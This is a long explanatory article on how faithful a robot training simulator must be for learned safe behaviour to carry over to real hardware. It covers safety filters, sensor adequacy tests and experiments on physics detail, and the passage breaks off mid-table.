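# How closely a training simulator must match real sensor data for safe behaviour to transfer

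## Why agents learn about danger in simulators, and what can go wrong

A simulator is a program that takes an agent's actions and produces what the agent would sense next. Engineers train robots and driverless cars in simulators because it is quick and cheap, and because some lessons are too dangerous to learn on the real machine. But a robot trained this way has only learned about the dangers in the program. Whether it avoids the real ones depends on the simulator's fidelity, which is how closely the simulator's output matches the way the robot would move and what its cameras, laser range-finders (lidar) and motion sensors would report in the same situation.

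A robot that delivers parcels in an office building may have to pass the top of an open staircase. The true state of its world includes where the top step is, how fast the robot is rolling and how much grip the floor gives. The robot can't observe this state directly. It has only observations, which are its sensor readings, and a policy, which is the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into motor commands. Two different states can produce the same observation. In poor light, for example, a dark carpet and a dark stairwell may both appear in the camera image as a patch of black pixels. For this reason, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), defines a policy as acting on a belief about the state, which the agent updates from its past observations and actions.

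### Learning by accident

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a policy. The robot tries actions and collects a reward for each parcel it delivers, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safer policy updates, points out that training typically starts from a random policy. Each version of the policy before the final one causes more accidents, and the robot learns about staircases by falling down them.

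Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary safe reinforcement learning because every intermediate policy must be safe, not only the final one. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent may deliver parcels badly while it learns, but it must stay safe in every episode, meaning every attempt from start to finish.

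An agent has to find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) treats this as the fundamental obstacle and argues that no method can offer a meaningful guarantee without some extra assumption. The simplest assumption is that the designers supply the exact safety rule in advance. For the delivery robot, the rule might be to stay a metre from the top step. That rule is good when applied to the true state, but it is only as useful as the robot's ability to work out from its observations where the top step is.

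In a simulator, accidents happen to a simulated robot, so the agent can learn from unsafe interactions that would be catastrophic in reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safe transfer from simulation, stresses this advantage. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a slipping grasp, which a simulator can stage a thousand times.

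To train against accidents, designers have to state what counts as one and how many they will accept. A safety violation is entry into a state that they have ruled out, here a fall down the stairs. In a world with any chance in it they can seldom demand a probability of exactly zero, so the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, sets a limit instead:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

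Here J(π) is the average total reward that the policy π earns, C(π) is the average total cost it incurs, and d is the safety budget. In an example from As and colleagues, a robot earns reward for approaching a goal and incurs cost for collisions. If a fall by the delivery robot has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, then C(π) is the expected number of falls per delivery, and d = 0.0001 allows an average of one fall in ten thousand deliveries. Keeping cost separate from reward matters because, under a single combined score, a policy could make up for a fall with enough quick deliveries.

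The budget is an average, though. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet it in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. A person standing at the foot of the stairs could be hurt during one delivery even if the other 9,999 are safe.

### Three ways to build a simulator

At each step, a simulator typically computes the next state from the current state and the action, and then the observation that the sensors would return. Simulators differ mainly in how much of this comes from real recordings.

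Engineers can write a simulator by hand. A physics engine calculates motion and contact, and a graphics engine draws what the camera would see. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, works this way. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes its custom-designed vehicles, buildings and roads, which run on a commercial game engine. Such a simulator uses little information from the real sensors, mostly settings such as field of view, resolution, mounting position and noise level. Even when these settings are right, the simulated readings can be wrong. Many simulators, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, add noise of one fixed size to every measurement, whereas real depth sensors lose readings in patterns, particularly where the distance to the nearest surface changes abruptly, as it does at the top of a staircase.

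A second method is to reconstruct a real scene from recordings. Someone carries a camera through the office, and software fits a three-dimensional model that reproduces the pictures. In a neural radiance field, the model is a neural network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. In Gaussian splatting, it is a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. The scene's appearance comes from real images, but the Shanghai team point out that engineers must still add collision surfaces, moving joints and physical properties such as mass and friction. Until they do, the simulator cannot model the robot falling down the stairs.

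Results with reconstructed scenes are good but not perfect. SplatSim, which adds Gaussian splats to a conventional physics engine, trained robot arm policies entirely on rendered images. These policies succeeded in 86.25% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. The figures measure only task success, so they don't show how the failures ended.

The remaining approach is to learn the simulator itself. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict future observations from past ones and the agent's chosen actions. Many world models compress the history so far into a latent state, an internal description of the situation, and predict from that. The model learns both how things move and how they look almost entirely from sensor recordings, and it has to extrapolate to anything the recordings lack. The Shanghai team observe that a model trained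 on demonstrations has few examples of failure and so tends to predict that actions succeed. If careful operators drove the delivery robot during recording, no recording contains a fall. ReQueST has this restriction by design, because it learns its simulator from people's recordings of safe behaviour. Errors are also harder to trace in a world model because they are spread across its weights, whereas an engineer can often trace an error in a physics engine to a particular parameter or missing mechanism.

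*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts physics simulators with learned ones in terms of assurance. A physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, while a learned one relies on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. The explicit assumptions are easier to check because someone wrote them down.

### The reality gap

However engineers build it, a simulator will differ from the world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between an artefact, behaviour or observation from a simulation and its real-world counterpart. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide it into parts, which the staircase illustrates well enough:

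- The perception gap lies in sensing. The simulated depth camera returns a clean edge at the top step, and the real one returns a ragged hole in the data.
- The actuation gap lies in motion. The simulated motors respond at once, the real ones lag, and the real robot stops several centimetres further on.
- The behaviour gap is the resulting difference in what the robot does, such as passing the stairs in simulation and going over them in reality.

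Lambertenghi and colleagues measured this with a small model car that had a camera and a depth sensor. The car drove round an indoor track with obstacles, and a simulated copy did the same. One driving system used separate modules for detecting obstacles, planning and control. On the harder obstacle layout, it completed all eight simulated runs without a failure but failed in four of eight real runs, with two collisions and two departures from the lane. When the researchers bypassed the detection module and gave the planner the true obstacle positions, the real failures fell to zero. The perception gap had therefore caused the failures, because the simulated sensor readings were too clean to expose the detector's weakness.

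The same experiment also produced the opposite error. A second driving system, a single network trained on real camera images, left the track in all five simulated runs on that layout but in none of the five real ones. Eight runs and five runs of a toy car are small samples, but they show that a simulator can err in both directions. Only the error in which the simulator fails to reveal a real failure puts anyone in danger.

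Concern about whether behaviour learned in simulators transfers to real robots goes back to evolutionary robotics in the early 1990s, when researchers bred robot controllers over many generations and needed simulators because real trials took too long. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of a near certainty that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". In 1995, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, reported that a controller evolved without sensor noise had learned to circle its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot could not repeat those turns and ran into things. Controllers transferred best when the simulated noise matched the measured noise.

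Brooks's near certainty has not held up for walking. Legged-robot policies trained entirely in simulation "now routinely transfer", as the Shanghai team puts it, to real machines without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer. Drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing. Manipulation is harder because contact, deformation and vision all differ between simulation and reality, and transfer there typically still involves some real data.

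Much of the success with walking depends on domain randomisation. When designers cannot make the simulator exactly right, they train the policy in many versions of it, hoping it will handle the real world as it would another version. Liu and David distinguish visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. The delivery robot might train in a thousand versions of the office, some with slippery floors and some with glaring windows.

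This makes policies more robust but does not guarantee safety. As and colleagues explain that randomisation normally enforces the budget on average over the simulated versions, and that the real cost can be higher, depending on how far simulated motion differs from real motion. If a robot trains equally on ten kinds of floor and falls only on the slipperiest, its average fall rate is a tenth of its rate on that floor. It can therefore meet the budget exactly in training and exceed it tenfold in any building with that kind of floor.

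### Looking real, succeeding and staying safe

Asking whether a simulator is good enough can mean asking whether it looks real, whether a policy that completes its task in simulation will also do so in reality, or whether a policy that avoids harm in simulation will also do so in reality. People often treat these as the same question, but the answers can differ.

Visual realism is a poor guide to the other two. Wang and colleagues warn that generated video can look convincing without correct physics. Even a faithful copy of a place doesn't ensure success in that place. The Shanghai team report an experiment with "digital cousins", generated scenes that keep what matters for interaction (where objects are, how they open or how a gripper can hold them) without copying the original. Policies trained on a set of cousins succeeded in 90% of trials in the original real scene, compared with 25%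 for policies trained on a single faithful replica.

Policies can transfer successfully from a simulator that contains no danger. Real2Render2Real turns a phone scan of an object and one video of a person handling it into thousands of rendered robot demonstrations, with collision modelling switched off. Policies trained on these did as well as policies trained on 150 demonstrations by human operators. This saves a lot of human effort on tasks where only the object's path matters. But the policies never encountered the consequences of hitting something in training, so their success rate is no evidence about collisions.

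Suppose that, in the staircase example, the delivery robot completes 98% of its deliveries in simulation and falls once in 20,000, half the rate the safety budget allows. The simulated depth camera closely matches the real one except at the top of the stairs, where afternoon sun makes the real camera drop readings. The policy treats missing readings as open floor, so in the real building the robot completes 97.8% of its deliveries but falls once in 500. Anyone comparing only success rates would call the transfer excellent, even though the robot falls at twenty times the rate the budget allows.

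The success rate barely moves because the stairs take up a few metres of a long route and most trips pass them at a distance. A simulator needs faithful corridors and doors to teach parcel delivery, but to teach safety it must faithfully render the edge of the stairs in one kind of light. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency, because two histories of observations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose the safe action. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in robots that handle objects, which can keep behaving unsafely even when they nominally complete the task.

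Training can make the mismatch worse. Aljalbout and colleagues note that policies may do well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies. A safety budget does not remove this incentive. If the shortest route runs close to the stairs, a policy that maximises reward will move towards them until the simulated risk uses up the budget. The real risk will then exceed the budget by whatever amount the simulator undercounts.

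The reverse is also possible. A robot that halts whenever a depth reading is missing might never fall, in simulation or in reality, but it might stay stopped for hours in a sunny corridor where readings keep dropping out. Safe behaviour would then have transferred without task success. The two need to be measured separately, and falls are much harder to measure. If a robot falls on average once in 500 deliveries, there is about an 82% chance of seeing no falls in 100 test runs.

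## Checking that the sensors can reveal the danger

Before paying for a more faithful simulator, engineers need to check that the delivery robot's sensors respond to the danger. If its camera shows a dark stairwell and a dark carpet as the same black patch, a perfect simulation of that camera will too, so greater fidelity can't help the robot tell them apart.

If the sensors don't reveal the danger, the consequences depend on how the engineers built the simulator. A hand-written simulator stores the position of the top step as a number, so it can at least count the falls. But the policy still receives the same black patch from both floors, so it may learn to stop at every dark patch. A world model that learned only from this camera has a worse problem, because nothing in the images distinguishes the two floors. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*,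 Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe this as the difference between known and unknown unknowns. A designer who lists the state variables by hand knows which of them the robot can't observe. A world model learns its own latent state from the recordings, and may leave out a quantity that the sensors never registered.

A model can predict sensor readings accurately and still miss a danger that the readings don't reveal. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track. The model receives only the pole's angle and how fast the angle is changing, but the danger is the end of the track, two metres from the centre on either side. In this frictionless system, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed. The paper compares a run in which the cart starts at rest in the centre with one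 in which it starts 1.5 metres along the track, moving at half a metre per second. The model receives identical readings in both runs, yet one cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds and the other leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. A model could predict every reading perfectly and give no warning of either accident. A monitor that used only the same readings and the motor commands couldn't warn of them either.

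Hidden quantities are not always this harmful. Mootz and colleagues prove that if a hidden quantity settles down by itself, designers can allow for it with a finite safety margin. If the delivery robot's load could shift by a few centimetres at most, for example, the designers could plan for the worst shift without measuring it. A guarantee becomes impossible when a hidden quantity leaves no trace in the model's inputs, grows without limit and makes the situation steadily less safe as it grows.

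### How a safety filter works

Much of the evidence on missing sensor information comes from safety filters, which let a policy's action through if it looks safe and replace it otherwise. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a 2026 paper on learning under such a filter, lists the filter's three usual parts: a monitor that scores the risk, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for switching between the ordinary policy and the fallback.

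Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built filters that work inside a world model to prevent failures that are easy to recognise but hard to write as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. A classifier first learns from labelled recordings to give each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the sweets have already spilled.

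By then it is too late to act. If a robot arm has yanked the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill whatever the arm does next, even though none has left the bag yet. The filter therefore needs a value that looks ahead:

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\}$$

Here z′ is the latent state the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will meet from now on if it always chooses the best available action. A negative value means that failure is already unavoidable. The filter lets the ordinary policy act while the value is comfortably positive and switches to the action with the highest value when it gets close to zero. Reinforcement learning finds these values from the world model's predictions, so the real arm doesn't have to cause any spills beyond those already in the recordings.

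In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, such a filter cut safety violations by 63.6% compared with running the same imitation-trained policy without it. But they acknowledge that even a perfect solution would only ensure that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

Model-predictive shielding is a simpler design that doesn't learn a value. It uses the world model to predict the consequences of the policy's next few planned actions, and finds the highest probability of failure at any step. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the robot carries out a prepared fallback instead, such as stopping.

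### A danger that the camera can't see

Kim and colleagues tested both designs on a real robot arm, using tasks in which a colour camera misses something important. They distinguish estimation gaps, where the observations don't show whether a violation is happening now, from prediction gaps, where the observations show a violation once it has happened but don't allow the robot to anticipate it reliably.

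To study an estimation gap, the researchers had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C. An operator recorded 180 trajectories of the arm lifting the pan, using a colour camera and an infrared camera. Software labelled a frame unsafe when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponded to 72°C. Part of the wax had often visibly melted by then, so the colour images contained some evidence of the heat.

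The researchers trained one filter on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared together. They had the arm's ordinary policy hold the pan on the hotplate indefinitely, so that only the filter could prevent overheating. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

The colour-only filter often intervened, but its learned fallback action usually left the pan where it was. Its world model predicted the effects of lifting poorly. On held-out recordings, it wrongly predicted a violation in 14.9% of samples, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one example, it predicted overheating while the arm was lifting the pan to safety. If the model predicts overheating whether or not the arm lifts the pan, the filter has no basis for choosing to lift it.

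In a toy simulation from the same paper, a vehicle starts on a hot disc and has to drive off before it overheats. However hot it gets, it looks burnt in the colour images only after it has left the disc. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the disc, where it overheats without looking burnt. With infrared, the filter learned to accelerate away. A safety test inside the colour-only world model would not catch this mistake, because the model's classifier detects overheating only once the vehicle looks burnt.

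### A danger that the camera sees too late

For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or filled with rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a violation. The arm had a colour camera on its wrist and a touch sensor on one finger. The camera could see rice on the plate but not inside the bottle. The researchers recorded 650 trajectories of tilting and pouring, half of them with an empty bottle, and trained world models with and without touch data.

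They then ran 50 trials with a filled bottle and no filter, using a policy trained to spill. Just before each spill, they recorded the probability of failure that each world model assigned to the planned movement. The colour-only model put it below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch did so for only one.

### Measuring what the sensors reveal

Running a robot until it burns or spills things is an expensive way to find a sensing problem. Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps that needs only labelled recordings and an encoder, which is the part of a world model that turns raw sensor readings into a compact set of numbers. The test measures how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about a safety label Y:

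$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, or the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation X. If a tenth of the frames are unsafe, H(Y) is about 0.47 bits. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | X). Dividing it by H(Y) gives a score from 0, if the observation provides no information about safety, to 1, if it fully determines the label.

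H(Y | X) is hard to compute directly for images, so the researchers estimate it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the encoder's output and returns the probability that the frame is unsafe. They train the probe on 80% of the recordings, use another 10% to adjust its probabilities to match how often violations occur, and evaluate it on the last 10%. They score it with cross-entropy, which is higher when the probe gives a low probability to the true outcome. On average, cross-entropy can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, H(Y | X), so the method gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

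| | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

For the wax, the colour camera's plain accuracy is respectable, but this measure can be misleading when few samples are unsafe. Only about a tenth of the samples in the study's prediction test were unsafe, and at that rate a program that labels every frame safe is right 90% of the time. Its information score would be zero, because its answer never depends on the image. If a tenth of the probe's evaluation frames were also unsafe, the probe's two accuracy figures imply that it caught only about a third of those unsafe frames.

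Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe frames, also shows the weakness when compared with the 50% that guessing would score. The colour camera's 62.6% is about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Kim and colleagues prefer mutual information because it separates the two cameras more sharply. The figures for wax are rough in any case, because the researchers had 40 trajectories for the probe and a tenth of that is four.

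The rice results could easily mislead a designer. The colour camera scores 0.962 because spilled rice is plain to see, and touch scores only 0.221, yet touch is the sensor that made the spills predictable. A test with the present label can't detect a prediction gap. The researchers look for such gaps by giving each world model three steps of history, having it predict the next 16 and comparing the predicted outcome with the recorded one. Even then, the averages barely show the difference, with the colour-only model right in 98.2% of cases and the model with touch in 98.5%. In the few cases where the two disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times in four.

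### Using extra sensors only in training

Fitting a missing sensor to every robot costs money, and the sensor may be fragile. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a car manufacturer could instead fit lidar to a small fleet of training cars and use their data to improve the driving policy of customers' cars, which have only cameras. The method uses the extra sensors to help train a world model, and trains the policy inside that model with only the sensors it will have later. On ten simulated tasks, these policies often did about as well as policies that kept the extra sensors.

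Kim and colleagues tried a version of this with the wax. They gave a world model only colour images but trained it to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With the filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 with the ordinary colour-only filter, and it needed no infrared camera when it ran.

The extra training did not make the temperature visible, as the new encoder's information score was 0.15, no better than before. The model did get better at predicting what actions do, so the filter learned that lifting the pan helps, but not exactly when to lift it. On average it intervened at an infrared brightness of 0.52, whereas the filter with a working infrared camera intervened at 0.70, much closer to the limit of 0.75. If brightness rises evenly over the camera's range of 57°C to 77°C, these figures correspond to about 67°C and 71°C. The timing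 also varied almost three times as much, so some pans would come off the heat well before they needed to.

The 100% lift rate slightly overstates how well the filter performed. The ordinary policy never removed the pan, so every pan eventually needed lifting, and a filter that lifted every pan immediately would also have scored 100%.

Other evidence for training-time sensing concerns task success. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a method in which a policy with touch sensors teaches one with only cameras. On four real tasks, the camera-only policy's average success rate was 22.5 percentage points higher than without this teaching, and 3.75 points below its teacher's. These results don't show whether the remaining failures were dangerous.

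Hu and colleagues discuss a limit to teaching called the "imitation gap", which arises when a student policy can't reproduce its teacher's actions because its own sensors don't provide the necessary information. Lifting the pan early works without knowing the temperature because early lifting is always safe. If acting too early were as unsafe as acting too late, no amount of infrared in training would be enough unless the colour images contained some clue to the temperature.

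### Calibrating the alarm

A prediction gap can need a different remedy. The colour-only model for the rice task assigned some risk to dangerous movements, but far too little, so Kim and colleagues kept the model unchanged and adjusted the threshold at which the filter intervenes. They chose the new threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method based on past cases. They ranked the 50 recorded spills by the failure probability the model had given each one beforehand. Aiming to let through at most about 12% of movements that would cause a spill, they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities.

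This threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. With the colour-only model, the filter therefore had to stop any movement with a predicted spill probability of at least 2%.

With these thresholds, both filters allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials (14%) with filled bottles, which is close to the target. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of movements and the colour-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration had made the colour-only filter about as safe as the other one, but only by making it stop most harmless movements.

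The guarantee depends on future spills resembling the recorded ones. Guaranteeing that at most a fraction δ of dangerous actions gets through also requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded failures. Fifty spills can support a limit of about 2% at best, and a limit of one in a thousand would require 999. Collecting that many failures is practical when a robot spills rice, but not when it falls down real stairs.

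### When the encoder discards the danger

A low information score doesn't prove that the sensor is at fault. The probe works from the encoder's output, which may leave out a danger that is visible in the raw image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found a clear case of this. They simulated a ball moving through a U-shaped maze, with a block whose position changed each episode. The block was visible in the camera images, and the system also received the ball's position and speed.

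The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state did not distinguish between the two scenes in any pair. It refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The encoder had learned to produce latent states useful for predicting the next latent state, and had discarded information about the block.

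In response, the researchers left the planner's world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. A filter with this encoder separated 86% of the pairs. They also tried adding the safety labels to the world model's training, but this raised the share of pairs separated to only 10%.

The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazardous actions, so that the comparison would be fair:

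| Where the safety labels entered | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner reached 72% of its goals with no filter, so adding the filter with the separate encoder did not reduce the share of goals it reached. However, 6% of episodes with this filter ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters and 37% with no filter.

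The filter on the planner's latent state met its overall limit but still accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. It met the limit because the ball's position and speed were enough to catch most other hazards, which made up for the ones it missed. A filter can meet a safety limit set over all dangers together while failing to detect almost every case of one danger, so designers should measure each danger separately.

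Mootz and colleagues also measure how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given latent state. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid every recorded hazard. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder. The real filters did better than this because they could make distinctions within a cell.

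All these results come from one simulated maze and one world model, and a separate encoder may not always be necessary. In the cart-and-pole study, Mootz and colleagues had more success changing the main encoder. They trained it so that the cart's position could be read from its output, and the typical error in that reading fell from 14 centimetres to less than 1. The improvement did not show in the model's ordinary prediction error. But that encoder received the cart's true position as an input instead of having to find it in an image, and its training put ten times as much weight on the safety term as the maze model's did.

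### Sensors that fail in some conditions

A sensor may also reveal a danger on most days and miss it on others. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in an investigation of driving in reduced visibility, such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine.

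NHTSA is concerned that the updated software may have the same weakness, and its investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In July 2026 it was still requesting information from Tesla and had not concluded that the cars were defective. But the crashes are a good reason to test sensors in the worst conditions a system will meet. They also show why poor camera visibility should be listed as a separate danger. A car that detects glare can slow down or warn its driver even if it can't detect what the glare is hiding.

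### Running the check

Designers can do most of this before they build a simulator. For the delivery robot, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. List the dangers separately, along with the conditions in which each might arise. The top of the stairs in afternoon sun is a different entry from the top of the stairs at night.
2. Collect recordings of safe and unsafe situations and label them with something more reliable than the robot's own sensors. In the wax experiment this was an infrared camera. For the stairs it could be a tape measure and a floor plan, with someone carrying the robot's camera to the edge so that nothing has to fall.
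3. Run the probe for each danger and condition, first with the label "unsafe now" and then with a later one, such as "unsafe within two seconds". Compare the score with that of a better sensor, because Kim and colleagues set no pass mark. Include a few seconds of history if the policy will have a memory, since a single frame may understate what it can work out.
4. If the score is low, train a fresh encoder on the raw readings with the safety labels alone. If that succeeds, the sensor is adequate and the original encoder is discarding the danger. If it fails even with plenty of labelled examples, the sensor is probably the problem.
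5. Add a sensor if the right action depends on something that the existing ones don't register. This also means collecting new training data. *HEARTH* (2026), a dataset for robots that need to take temperature into account, used 1,200 demonstrations for three tasks. If a sensor is too expensive to run all the time, the robot can save it for the moments when it would reveal most about future safety, an approach that Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, have tested in a simulated example.
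6. Use the extra sensor only in training if a cautious action is safe whatever the hidden quantity turns out to be, and if the task can tolerate the needless interventions.
7. Otherwise, restrict the task. If the robot's depth camera can't find the top step in direct sun, the building's managers can fit a blind or a gate, or send the robot by another corridor in the afternoon.

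## Deciding which parts of the simulator need high fidelity

Suppose the delivery robot passes the mutual-information test, so its depth camera responds to the top of the stairs. The engineers now have to simulate the camera, wheels, brakes, floors and lighting, and they don't have the resources to simulate all of them accurately. Some gains in fidelity may not make the trained policy safer, so the engineers need to work out which ones do.

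Several experiments contradict this. Each changes only one part of a simulator, or replaces it with the real thing, and measures the effect on the policy.

### Detailed physics against simple motion

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) challenged the assumption in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, using legged robots navigating unfamiliar buildings. Once a second, the policy used a depth image to set how fast the robot should move and turn. A separate controller converted those speeds into leg movements. The researchers trained policies for three robots (A1, AlienGo and Spot) in two simulators (Habitat and iGibson), with two versions of the physics. The detailed version calculated joint torques and foot contacts 240 times a second. The simple version left out leg physics and moved the robot's body to wherever the set velocity would take it, unless an obstacle was in the way.

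Spot was the only robot tested in the real world, with 15 runs for each kind of policy in an office lobby that was new to it. Policies trained with simple motion reached the goal every time. Policies trained with detailed physics reached it in 40% of runs when trained in Habitat and about 67% when trained in iGibson.

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the simple simulator is faster. In a comparison using A1, it produced 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven. The other is that policies overfit to physics that is detailed but wrong. An A1 policy trained with Habitat's detailed physics succeeded in 49.8% of runs there, but in only 22.3% with iGibson's detailed physics, even though both simulators use the same physics engine. A policy that can't cope with a change of simulator will probably struggle with a change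 to reality. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because the policies trained with detailed physics always had less practice too.

Simulator speed may matter even more for safety than for task success, because dangerous situations are rare. If a robot comes close to a staircase once in every 10,000 simulated steps (an invented figure), it gets 50,000 chances to learn about stairs in 500 million steps, but only 5,000 in 50 million. In a slower simulator, the robot has to learn much more from each encounter to make up for having fewer of them.

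The study mainly measured success, though, and its evidence on safety is indirect. The researchers counted how often Spot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. Policies trained with simple motion in Habitat did so an average of 3.1 times per run, compared with 41.2 and 12.9 for the two kinds trained with detailed physics, the second of which used iGibson. But the manufacturer's own collision avoidance was always on and set to act at 10 centimetres, so nobody knows how many of these approaches would have ended in a collision. The less successful policies also took longer over each run. The averages per command are about 0.12, 0.38 and 0.17, which still favours simple motion, but by a fairly small margin over iGibson.

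In *EIDA*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured collisions for a four-legged Go2 robot with lidar. They trained its policies in a fast two-dimensional simulator with no leg physics. For the baseline policy, they used the simulator's standard motion model. For the improved version, they fitted two small models to recordings of the robot. One predicts how far the body moves and turns after a command, and the other predicts the velocity reading that the robot's software will then pass to the policy. They also gave the policy its last five velocity readings so that it could infer how the robot had been responding.

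On two real obstacle courses, the baseline policy hit something in 16 of 20 trials and the improved one in none of 20. The improved policy's true collision rate could still be as high as about 14%, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The improvement required only about 44 minutes of recorded driving for training and another 33 minutes for validation, and a policy took about five minutes to train.

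A simulator has to reproduce what the sensor reports, including its errors. Qian and colleagues also tried calculating the simulated velocity reading from the predicted motion instead of modelling it separately, which made the reading agree with how the simulated robot moved. In tests with a wheeled robot, in a physics-based simulator that stood in for reality, this cut the success rate from 81.7% to 53.0%, below the 71.7% achieved with the baseline simulator, which had neither fitted model. The real velocity estimate has lags and quirks, and the policy had learned to act on a cleaner reading than it would receive outside training.

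Detail can also obstruct learning. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in large humanoid robots. A heavy robot needs stiff joint control to hold itself up, but this stiffness means that the random movements of early training quickly require more torque than the motors can supply. By the paper's scaling argument, doubling a robot's size halves the torque available relative to the stiffness it needs. When an accurate simulator enforces these torque limits from the start of training, the robot learns slowly or not at all.

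In a case study from one position paper, the Apollo humanoid first learned to walk in an idealised simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. A second policy then learned to imitate those movements in a simulator that engineers had carefully matched to the real machine, and this policy went onto the robot. The paper has only this one case study and gives no failure rates. Still, using the accurate simulator last makes sense for safety, because the policy that reaches the robot has trained within its real limits.

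### Separating sensing from motion

Lambertenghi and colleagues separated the two main gaps most clearly, using a small car on an indoor track. They ran tests in full simulation, in full reality and in two hybrid setups.

The vehicle-in-the-loop test combined real motion with simulated sensing. Motion-capture cameras followed the real car as it drove on the real track, and the simulator placed a virtual car in the same position and sent that car's sensor readings to the driving system. In the mixed-reality test, the driving system received the real car's sensor readings with virtual obstacles blended in. For the depth sensor, software kept the shorter of the real and virtual distances at each pixel.

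The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure. The modular system detects obstacles with its depth sensor, and the single network steers directly from camera images.

| Test | Modular system, hard layout | Single network, hard layout | Single network, unfamiliar room |
|---|---|---|---|
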